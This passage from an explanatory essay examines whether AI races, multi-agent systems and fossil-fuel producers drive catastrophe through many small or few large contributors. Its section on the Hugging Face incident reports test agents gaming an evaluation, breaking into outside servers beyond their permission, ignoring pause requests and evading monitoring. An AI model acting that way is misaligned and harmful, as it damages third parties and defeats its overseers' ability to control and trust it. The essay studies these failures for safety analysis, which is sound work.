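Six AI and chip companies then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Gan points out that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The audits might make each system safer, but in Gan's model they would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from going faster.

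On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the longest and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks. He wanted to improve security and alignment (how well the model does what its developers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that over 100 more employees would follow. Smaller-scale research continued.

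*Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software blogger at Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that the company kept releasing products. One new model came out ten days after the September essay. The blogger accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

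The pauses disprove the simplest version of the race theory, in which no company ever slows down by itself. They are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader gives up some of its lead for safety. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week pause would use up half its lead. OpenAI's summer pause fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, since it came after an incident that made the danger to OpenAI itself look greater. A company that kept waiting after a rival had overtaken it would be better evidence against a race, but none is known to have done so in these pauses.

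They also remained voluntary. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

### Is it really a race?

AI companies have competed without a finish line or a single winner. Several have stayed within months of each other, and all of them have found customers. If second place pays well, a company has much less reason to take risks for first place. That could change if AI systems become able to build their own successors, because a lead of a few months might then grow so fast that nobody could catch up. The competition therefore becomes more like a race as the companies get closer to automating their own research.

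Competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top". When people choose a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's success draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as a race for better practices. He thinks the better practices don't make up for the race to superintelligence if even the best of them are inadequate.

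*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races to build artificial general intelligence makes its opponents more likely to race too, so it gains less than it expects. Talking about a race might have the same effect. In the simpler version of the stag hunt above, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If speeches about winning lower that estimate from 60 to 40 per cent on both sides, both will race, even though neither wants to win more than it did before.

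In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, such talk would make no difference. It is hard to tell from history which description is right, because governments that already expect a race also talk about it more. Promises to slow down could raise each side's estimate in the same way, if the other side can check them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing tends to promote secrecy, which would make such promises harder to check.

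### Does slowing down help less careful rivals?

Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The argument can be made with numbers. Suppose a careful company's system would be safe with probability 0.8 and a careless rival's with probability 0.3. By waiting, the careful company could raise its own figure to 0.9, but with probability *q* the rival would overtake it. The chance of a safe outcome is then

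0.9(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.9 − 0.6q,

which is better than 0.8 only if *q* is below one-sixth. So a careful leader can make the world less safe by waiting too long. The trouble is that every company can think of itself as the careful one.

This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but it is weak against a joint slowdown, because *q* need not rise if the careless rival has to wait too. Amodei's estimate of a 6-to-12-month lead suggests roughly how long American companies could wait without China's agreement.

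According to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, competitors who agreed to slow down could be accused of running a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. Amodei therefore wants a law, which might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because only large companies can afford to comply with such rules. Amodei replies that the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide where the frontier begins. The companies could be right about the danger and still, as Sacks suggests, want the rules in order to hold back smaller competitors.

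### How AI differs from a depleted commons

Having few users protects a pasture fairly well. In the herders' model, three herders together still earn 75 per cent of the best possible profit. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster is 50 to 67 per cent with only two teams, if enmity is 1 and skill matters no more than it does in the table. Herders divide the grass, but only one team can win the prize, so a single rival can make a team reckless.

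The harm also comes about differently than on a shared pasture, where every extra animal eats some of the grass. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the losing teams do no direct damage. They make the winner less careful, and the winner's system alone then causes the disaster. This resembles an arms build-up ending in one country's first strike. Gan's model is closer to a commons, because each company's systems add to the total danger and the race uses up time that all of them need for safety research.

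A company that causes a global catastrophe could lose everything it has, which should make it more cautious than a herder, but only if its managers believe in the danger. They have less evidence to judge by than herders do. No one knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it, and in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players cooperated badly when they didn't know where the threshold was.

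AI companies have one advantage over herders. A company that finds a better way to test for dangerous behaviour can publish the method and still use it, whereas a herder who gives grass to a rival loses it.

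## Can AI systems that are each safe cause a disaster together?

In Armstrong and colleagues' race, one unsafe system causes the disaster, so it would not happen if every company knew how to build safe ones. But that knowledge would not keep the lake clean. If each of the 100 firms let an AI agent decide how to dispose of its waste, and each agent faithfully kept its firm's costs down, every agent would dump the waste in the lake, which would be as dirty as before. Each agent would still be safe in the usual sense, since it would do what its user wanted and cause little harm by itself.

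So faithful AI agents can at least ruin a lake. Four accounts describe how something similar might happen to a whole civilization.

### Companies that run themselves

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, tells several versions of one story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Companies start using software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can do most of their work. The more a company automates, the faster it makes deals, so its competitors have to automate too. Automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities begin trading mainly with each other until, as a group, they need nothing from outside. They then replace their remaining staff, who get generous severance pay.

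Hardly anyone objects, because goods are cheap and plentiful. Regulators cannot follow the transactions, and they have no case under competition law because consumers seem better off. By the time people realise that the companies' goals don't include human survival, they depend on these companies for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up or spoil the farmland, the drinking water and eventually the oxygen.

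Critch varies the details of the story to show that they matter little. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, regulators keep up for a while, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and grow faster, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Each version ends the same way because the pressure to produce continues no matter who takes each step. tkgilbert, who contributed to the idea, therefore recommends looking at market structure, such as monopolies, unions and regulation, more than at particular firms.

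Critch's argument is least convincing in the step from automation to neglect. A fully automated company could trade in the same network and still do what its shareholders wanted, and it would then have no reason to destroy their food supply. Critch's companies destroy it because their real objectives, which came from training, are opaque and nobody has matched them to human welfare. These companies are therefore not safe in the strict sense, although none of them could destroy humanity alone.

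Competition might still squeeze people out if serving them is costly. Suppose two automated companies start at the same size and earn 10 per cent a year on their capital. One reinvests everything. The other pays a fifth of its profits to its human owners, so it grows by 8 per cent a year. After 50 years it has 29 per cent of their combined capital, and after 100 years 14 per cent. Its owners still get richer, because the company is 47 times its original size after 50 years. The owners are in danger only if the other company can outbid them for something in fixed supply, such as farmland. A government could reserve farmland for people, so the danger also depends on governments being too weak or too slow to do so.

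Critch also describes a much faster disaster, in which two countries promise massive retaliation for any attack, both build systems to detect one, and one of the systems malfunctions. Having people watch the screens doesn't help if the screens are wrong. One error is enough to start this war, but it kills everybody only because both sides had prepared to answer any attack with annihilation.

### Institutions that wear out

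In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts Ord's single decisive event with an "accumulative" path that starts with harms AI systems already cause. AI systems spread false information, manipulate people, leak private data, discriminate, help criminals break into computers and put people out of work. Each harm is limited, but together they weaken elections, markets and trust between people. A moderate shock that a healthier society would have survived then sets off failures that spread from one institution to another until the damage is irreversible.

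An invented example shows how small each step towards disaster could be. Suppose the chance that a society meets a shock it cannot survive is about 0.1 per cent a year, and doubles with every unit of resilience the society loses. Ten disruptions each remove half a unit. The first raises the yearly risk from about 0.10 to 0.14 per cent, which no one would notice. All ten together raise it to 3.1 per cent, which increases the chance of collapse within a century from 9 to 96 per cent.

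But if the society regained half a unit after each disruption, the risk would always return to 0.1 per cent. The argument therefore depends on AI doing damage faster than courts, newspapers and voters can repair it. Kasirzadeh does not specify where the critical thresholds lie. Several of the harms on the list also come from criminals or badly built systems, so better systems would prevent some of the damage.

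### People who are no longer needed

"Gradual Disempowerment", a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, gives the most relevant account. Economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, every employer and ministry has a reason to use it, and people could lose their influence without any AI system disobeying anyone.

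People then lose their bargaining power. A general strike stops most of the economy if human workers produce 60 per cent of a country's output, but is only a nuisance if they produce 5 per cent. Losing influence in one area also weakens people's position in others. Companies that earn money without workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and a government funded by taxes from those companies has less need to please voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which are often less accountable to their citizens. A permanent loss of human influence in this way would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

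People can keep some influence without working, though. Pensioners in rich democracies benefit greatly from public spending because they vote. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. But pensioners live in countries that still need younger people's work, and no country has yet had to keep its promises to a whole population whose work it didn't need. The main question is whether votes and property rights would last once they were people's only source of power.

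### Failures between AI agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, offer a catalogue of ways for groups of AI agents to fail. They distinguish three outcomes:

- Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate between agents that have the same goal, as when two self-driving cars each expect the other to give way.
- Conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals, such as those of the firms on the lake.
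- Collusion is cooperation that people did not want, for example between pricing agents that keep prices high.

They also list seven factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents with private information deceive or misjudge one another |
| Network effects | A small change in a few agents or connections alters the behaviour of the whole group |
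| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents that behave badly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that react to each other set off feedback loops, as in the 2010 flash crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or carry out threats made by mistake |
| Emergent agency | Harmless systems combine into a group with dangerous abilities or goals |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents at once, or one compromised agent affects the rest |

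Hammond and colleagues give three reasons why aligning each agent is not enough. Agents that serve rival owners will still come into conflict, errors that are tolerable in one agent can compound in a network, and a group can develop abilities that none of its members has. The paper does not estimate how likely any of these failures is. Groups of advanced AI agents were still rare when it appeared in February 2025, but researchers have since tested many more of them.

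### Experiments with a shared resource

The best-known test is GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in GovSim sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models on the fishery, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Five agents fished for up to twelve rounds. The lake held at most 100 fish, and whatever they left doubled before the next round, up to that limit. Each round, the group needed 35 fish, seven per agent, and could safely take 50. If each agent took 12 instead of 10, they would empty the lake in the third round.

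In half of the runs, the agents could also pass laws. They wrote each law as a short computer program, previewed its effects and voted on it. Rehm repeated the test with a lake that gradually shrank until it could barely support the group over the whole game, and with one that shrank further. The table gives the share of 40 runs that lasted all twelve rounds without any agent starving.

| | Without laws | With laws |
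|---|---|---|
| **Plenty of fish** | 52.5% | 75% |
| **Barely enough fish** | 5% | 5% |
| **Too few fish** | 0% | 2.5% |

The top row is the fairest test of restraint, because everybody could have eaten well for the whole game. Without laws, newer models still failed nearly half the time. Laws seem to have helped, as they helped Ostrom's players, but the improvement is not statistically significant once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons.

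In the bottom row, the shrunken lake could supply only 28 fish a round, too few to feed five agents even with restraint. Exiling one agent would have cut demand to exactly 28. Agents often proposed such laws, but when the preview named the agent to be exiled, the law passed only 1.6 per cent of the time. In a separate experiment by Rehm, the same exile rule passed 8 per cent of the time when it took effect at once and the preview named the agent to be exiled, and 55 per cent when it took effect later. Starting the group with a reserve of 100 units raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and all five agents remained in ten of the eleven successful runs. The outcome therefore depended heavily on how the designers set up the vote and on the size of the group's starting reserve.

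In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of the same model could not talk to each other. Each managed a small electricity producer with spare power by day and a shortage at night. They could store power, reduce their own demand, and add to or draw on a shared reserve that renewed itself like a fish stock. Their instructions were to keep their own supply going and did not mention protecting the reserve.

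Copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than the reserve's fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, they overdrew it. They asked for an average of 1.21 times what the reserve could replace in the first twelve rounds, and it fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. This left the agents with less power later in the game.

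The problem here differed from that of Hardin's herders, who ruin the pasture because each of them gains from overuse. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that four purely selfish players would sustain the reserve if they valued each round's service at 95 per cent of the round before. The models acted as though they gave later rounds much less weight than that. A more far-sighted model might therefore solve this problem without any new rules, but foresight would not help on the lake, where dumping is the better choice for each firm every year.

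Both experiments used simple games and mostly small or mid-range models. Ostrom's human players also overused their resource when they could not talk to each other.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents did real damage in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were among tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI was running to test several models on difficult hacking tasks, and each agent was supposed to work alone. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

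On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

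The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, and they reached dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

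The agents also organised themselves. One sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Agents told each other to wait or stop, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the group. They also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, compares them to people in a disaster who lose their usual means of communication and gather on whatever channel still works. He points out that a group can coordinate well while acting on a false belief or doing something it has no permission to do, and this group did both.

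METR's counts are approximate because it could not read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI systems that were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed.

### Aggregation, coordination or a shared fault?

The agents did not start out safe. OpenAI found that complicated forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Unauthorised communication had also increased, probably because the company had trained agents to work together on other tasks. OpenAI's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, describes a model trained for persistence and collaboration. That model did most of the damage. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,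 reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of METR's report, attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Much of the incident was therefore one fault copied many times, like the CrowdStrike update. But copying alone would have produced many separate cheats. If 1,200 isolated agents each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way into an outside company, about one would get in on average. If the agents could communicate, the first to get in could tell the others how, and hundreds could follow. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about the cheating, since one agent's discovery let every agent on the board get a correct answer without effort. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the process to an epidemic, which needs a first case, a way to spread and enough contact to keep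 going.

Contact with other agents also changed what individual agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined it. OpenAI describes one agent that had decided not to harm real systems but then treated another agent's "GO" message, which set a six-minute deadline, as permission. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

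Aggregation in the strict sense played a smaller part. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. But a handful of agents carried out the main steps of the break-in, and the attack did not need 700. The incident is best described as a fault the agents shared, which coordination made much worse.

Later experiments suggest that agents need little encouragement to coordinate. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), one configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it, though no rule forbade this. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), agents tried to cheat in nearly every run, and they contacted other agents much more often when a sentence in their instructions said they had been trained to collaborate. The paper calls this "crude evidence" that training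 for teamwork can encourage unwanted teamwork. In a separate incident, agents calling themselves OpenAI systems made about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, some of them trading answers and ways around restrictions, according to a reconstruction cited in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*.

The break-in is therefore poor evidence that safe systems can cause a disaster together. It is good evidence for the narrower point that a company that tests its agents one at a time can badly underestimate what they will do when they interact.

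### Would good AI agents help people to cooperate?

An AI agent that serves its user well should also help that user reach useful agreements. It could negotiate with thousands of other agents at once and check whether they keep their agreements. In the lake example, each firm's agent could sign a contract that commits the firm to treat its waste only if the other 99 firms sign too. If one firm refuses, the contract fails and everyone dumps, so that firm loses 200 instead of 3. Every agent would therefore sign out of self-interest.

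Such a contract is as fragile as any treaty that needs everyone's consent, because one mistaken refusal can stop it from taking effect. A contract that needs only 90 signatures is much less fragile, but each firm would again prefer to let others sign. Binding promises can also do harm, because agents that can make them can also commit themselves to threats.

The bigger difficulty is that agents can only reach agreements their users would accept. If a country gains from burning coal, its agent would bargain to burn more. Future generations would have no agent unless somebody appointed one. Agents that are good at cooperating may also cooperate against outsiders, as colluding firms do. Skilled negotiators would probably solve many of the problems where every party to the negotiation gains, but fewer of those where the people who would lose are not represented.

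### Would anyone notice in time?

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the attack. One team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the alarm to agents using an improvised message board but decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service that held the board. Staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The people in charge of the repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

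OpenAI had a system that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Once the company understood what had happened, it stopped the tests and delayed its training runs. So people do respond to a clear incident with a clear victim, even if late.

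AI reviewers that are copies of one model share its blind spots, so they may all miss the same error. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that a supervisor cannot easily tell this shared mistake from real agreement, because every copy confidently reaches the same conclusion.

Gradual disempowerment would be harder to stop for a different reason. People would see it happening, but each step would bring cheaper goods or better services, and there might never be a day when something obviously went wrong. Governments would have a reason to act early, because the first people to lose their jobs would still have votes and working neighbours. That reason would weaken with each further job AI took over, so society might notice the problem in time but put off acting until it no longer could.

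### Is one misaligned system the greater danger?

*The Polarity Problem* argues that a world with several powerful AI systems tends to be safer than a world with one. The obvious reason is that several systems can restrain each other, whereas nothing can restrain a single system stronger than everybody else. If this is right, researchers should worry first about a single misaligned system.

How much it helps to have many AI systems depends on what a misaligned one can do by itself. Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned.

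| | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One dominant system | 10% |
| Ten independent systems, and at least five must be misaligned to overpower the rest | 0.2% |
| Ten independent systems, and one misaligned system is enough | 65% |
| Ten systems with the same training, all aligned or all misaligned | 10% |

Ten systems are safer than one if defence is easier than attack and the systems fail independently. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not fail independently, because most ran on the same model, and the few that refused could not stop the others. Critch adds that competition between many systems favours whichever system produces fastest, which could make each one more likely to neglect people.

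Work on aligning individual systems is valuable in either case. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, which might have prevented the break-in. This training would not help with the polluted lake, because the agents there already do what their owners want.

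## Are the contributors many and small, or few and large?

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies how societies collapse, blames global risks on "agents of doom" rather than on humanity's many small acts. By this he means the military-industrial complex, the fossil fuel industry and big technology companies. *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, in the Burlington Gazette, reprints an interview in which he says the threats come from "small groups who bring out the worst in us", not from human nature. CSER, a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, quotes him as saying that their common source is "secretive, unchecked, power".

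Kemp objects partly because blaming "humanity" for climate change treats a subsistence farmer and an oil executive alike, which can benefit the executive. In the mid-2000s, for example, BP advertised a calculator for people to work out their own carbon footprints. But Kemp also makes a factual claim about how many contributors there are. If he is right, fewer real dangers fit the aggregate route than seem to.

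Arnscheidt and colleagues, who include Kemp, give three figures to support the view that the contributors are few and large. Seventy-eight fossil fuel producers account for more than 70 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions to date, nine states have nuclear weapons, and a handful of companies lead in AI. The second and third figures are hard to dispute, but the first needs updating.

### How concentrated is fossil fuel production?

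The figure of 78 comes from InfluenceMap's *The Carbon Majors Database* (2024), which traces emissions from fossil fuels and cement to their producers. The latest edition, *Carbon Majors 2024 Data Update*, covers 178 producers, which together account for 70 per cent. The shares of the largest 78 add up to about 64 per cent.

The difference probably comes more from a change in accounting than from new emissions. The earlier edition counted China's coal industry as a single producer, while the new one divides its output since 2005 among separate companies. The two largest entries are still the former Soviet Union and China's coal industry before 2005, which together account for almost 12 per cent of historical emissions. Each had a vast number of mines, so the number of contributors depends partly on whether a planned economy counts as one actor.

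Current production is more concentrated. In 2024, 32 companies supplied the fuel and cement behind over half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, compared with 38 companies five years earlier. Some of that drop comes from mergers, which don't affect the climate. State-owned companies account for more than half of these emissions and investor-owned companies for about a quarter. ExxonMobil, Chevron, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips together account for 5.5 per cent. The database leaves out deforestation and other land-use changes, which cause about an eighth of all carbon dioxide emissions.

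Fossil fuel producers are few compared with the world's drivers, but none could cause most of the warming alone. The largest, Saudi Aramco, accounts for 4.3 per cent of fossil emissions.

### Whose tonne is it?

Suppose Aramco pumps some oil, Shell refines and sells it, and a driver burns it. InfluenceMap attributes the carbon dioxide from the exhaust to Aramco, because it counts the fuel a company extracts and excludes fuel it buys from others. Accounting by consumer would attribute the same carbon dioxide to the driver. Nearly 90 per cent of the emissions in InfluenceMap's database come from customers burning the producers' fuel, so most of them could equally be attributed to consumers.

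If five equal companies sell fuel to a million equal drivers, each company is responsible for 20 per cent of the emissions when they are counted by producer, and each driver for a millionth when they are counted by consumer. Each method covers all the emissions, so adding the two totals would count every tonne twice. Neither method is physically more correct, because the emissions require both a producer to extract the oil and a driver to burn the fuel.

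Consumers' emissions are also very unequal. The economist Lucas Chancel estimated in 2022 that the highest-emitting tenth of the world's population caused 48 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2019, while the lowest-emitting half caused 12 per cent. On average, someone in the top tenth emitted 20 times as much as someone in the bottom half. The top 1 per cent caused about 17 per cent, mostly through their investments, since Chancel assigns some of a company's emissions to its owners. These groups largely match the rich and the poor. But the top 1 per cent is still more than 70 million people, so even the highest-emitting consumers are numerous.

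### Do the large producers have a choice?

Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that a few powerful bodies create much of the danger, but add that they work within systems that reward them for doing so. Oil companies make large profits by selling fuel that billions of people have good reason to buy. Governments defend their nuclear arsenals as a rational strategy. Competition also favors the companies that do best for themselves, whether or not the world benefits. Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* quotes ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, who likewise says that his product "is in great demand".

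The producers also help shape the system that rewards them. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite fossil fuel companies' decades-long disinformation campaign and their government subsidies. InfluenceMap rates companies' lobbying on climate policy from A+ to F, and five of the nine large investor-owned producers it assessed scored D or lower. At the COP30 climate summit in November 2025, more than 80 countries backed a plan for moving away from fossil fuels, but opponents blocked it. Inside Climate News reports that the opponents controlled 17 of the 20 largest emitters of 2024.

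Kemp's case is most convincing on political influence. A driver and an oil company may both be responding to prices, but only the oil company can spend millions to keep the rules as they are.

### Would someone else take their place?

One way to judge how much a contributor matters is to ask whether another would take its place if it disappeared. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used a similar test to identify structural risks.

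Take an oil company that supplies 1 per cent of the world's oil. If it goes bankrupt, a rival will probably buy its fields and keep pumping, so almost nothing changes. If it closes its wells for good, the price of oil rises, other producers sell more, and buyers use less. Suppose that for each 1 per cent rise in price, other producers sell 0.6 per cent more and buyers use 0.4 per cent less. The price then rises by about 1 per cent, rivals replace 60 per cent of the missing oil, and consumption falls by the remaining 40 per cent. In general, if *s* is the response of supply and *d* the response of demand, rivals replace a share

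s / (s + d).

If motorists who use 1 per cent of the oil give up driving instead, the price falls by about 1 per cent, so producers sell 0.6 per cent less and other buyers use 0.4 per cent more. A litre that a motorist leaves unbought therefore cuts consumption by 0.6 litres, compared with 0.4 litres for one that a producer leaves in the ground. The two effects add up to one litre whatever the values of *s* and *d*. This offers a way to divide a tonne between its producer and its consumer, which neither method of accounting does. The shares would change if electric cars made it easier to stop buying petrol, because *d* would rise and closing a well would cut consumption by more.

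The numbers are invented, but coal offers some evidence that other producers replace lost supply. According to InfluenceMap's 2024 report, emissions from investor-owned coal production fell by 28 per cent between 2015 and 2022, while those from state-owned companies rose by 29 per cent and world coal consumption grew by almost 8 per cent. State-owned producers might have expanded anyway to meet demand at home, so some of this growth may not be replacement. A sudden loss of supply is harder to replace. The Global Carbon Project projects a 1.9 per cent fall in emissions from oil in 2026, probably a short-term response to the energy shock that followed the conflict with Iran.

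A single motorist who cancels a trip affects the same market, but only by a tiny amount. Nobody else makes the trip in their place, but petrol becomes imperceptibly cheaper, so other people burn slightly more of it. With the invented numbers, total emissions fall by about 60 per cent of what the trip would have produced. It is debatable whether so small a change affects the harm at all, as Budolfson and Kagan's dispute showed.

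The disappearance of a nuclear state could have the opposite effect to that of an oil company. In Richardson's model, two rivals with a reaction of 0.5, a restraint of 1 and a grievance of 10 each settle at 20 units of arms. If one disappears, the other has nothing to react to and settles at 10. The total falls from 40 to 10, so removing a state that holds half of the arms cuts the total by three-quarters. With a reaction of 0.9, the total falls by 95 per cent.

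However, the model leaves out allies. If the United States gave up its nuclear weapons, Japan or South Korea might build their own, because both rely on American protection. No country replaced the six bombs that South Africa dismantled around 1990, but other countries hadn't relied on those bombs for protection.

An AI company is easier to replace than a nuclear state. If Amodei is right that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the others would soon build whatever the missing company would have built, perhaps with the help of its former engineers. If all the American leaders disappeared, Chinese developers might need 6 to 12 months to catch up. One company's exit could still make the rest more careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a team with no rivals has no reason to cut safety, so the loss of one team matters most when only two are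 left.

### Who is responsible when many people take part?

A contributor that is easy to replace can still be at fault. A hired killer could truthfully say that the client would have found somebody else, but few people would accept that as an excuse. The replacement test measures how much an actor changes the outcome, which is only part of what determines blame.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the wider difficulty "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge, which can hold a minister responsible for something she could neither have known about nor prevented. Or they blame everyone, and nobody in particular has to answer for it. Thompson proposed judging each person by what they contributed and whether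 they acted knowingly and freely.

By that standard, a commuter who drives because there is no bus bears far less responsibility for climate change than an oil company that understands the damage and pays to mislead voters about it. The company might argue that a rival would have sold the same oil, but that would not excuse misleading voters.

Kemp's "agents of doom" are made up of many people. For example, the OpenAI staff who repaired the AI agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face did not know how much the agents had been using it. Treating OpenAI as one large actor identifies who should pay for the damage, but not which person should have stopped the test.

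Courts and legislatures have begun to divide responsibility among companies. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the German energy company RWE over the danger that melting glaciers posed to his community. InfluenceMap puts RWE's share of historical fossil emissions at 0.37 per cent. A German court dismissed the case in May 2025, but accepted that companies could in principle be liable for climate damage. New York has passed a law requiring large fossil fuel companies to pay $75 billion. Such payments make it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by pointing to the many other contributors, but they don't settle how much of each tonne customers should pay for.

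Kemp's account also leaves out people who want to cause destruction. In the chapter *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) proposes studying them together with the agents of doom. Torres sorts malicious agents by four possible goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting a global war, and causing human extinction. Torres then asks who would be most responsible if a global catastrophe had already happened, and uses this question to introduce Kemp's idea.

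Combining the two approaches is useful because a catastrophe might need both kinds of actor. A terrorist could steal a pathogen from a well-funded laboratory, or a cruel leader could inherit nuclear weapons that more cautious governments had built. But even the combined scheme has no obvious place for the patients and doctors who slowly make antibiotics less effective.

### Which dangers come from many small actors?

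| Danger | Contributors | If one disappeared | Many small actors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Antibiotic resistance** | Patients, doctors and farmers almost everywhere | Almost nothing would change | Yes |
| **Climate change** | Billions of consumers and fewer than 200 large producers | One consumer would hardly matter, and rivals would partly replace one producer | Yes for consumers, only partly for producers |
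| **Nuclear war** | Nine states, two of them with most of the warheads | Its rivals would have less reason to arm | No |
| **The AI race** | A handful of leading companies | The others would catch up within months | No |

Kemp's objection is strongest for nuclear weapons and AI. Either of the two largest arsenals could cause a global catastrophe by itself, and an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. In AI, competition among several companies may create the danger, but one company's system could do the damage.

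Climate change fits the aggregate route however the emissions are counted, since even Aramco's share is far too small to produce most of the warming. The small number of producers matters more for the remedy. Governments could act at the source, as they did with CFCs, by limiting or taxing fossil fuels at the mine or the well. Buyers would still bear part of the cost through higher prices.

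## Is this route more likely than a single malicious actor?

With nuclear war and the AI race mostly outside the aggregate route, supporters of the comparative claim have fewer examples than they might expect. They can still put together a reasonable case from four premises:

- A single malicious actor needs a motive, the means and enough secrecy, all at the same time.
- An aggregate process needs only ordinary incentives, and several are already under way.
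- People unite against an attacker, but they contribute to aggregate harm themselves.
- The largest human-made global risks so far arose from many separate acts.

All four are at least partly true. Whether they make the aggregate route more likely is much less clear.

### What an attacker needs

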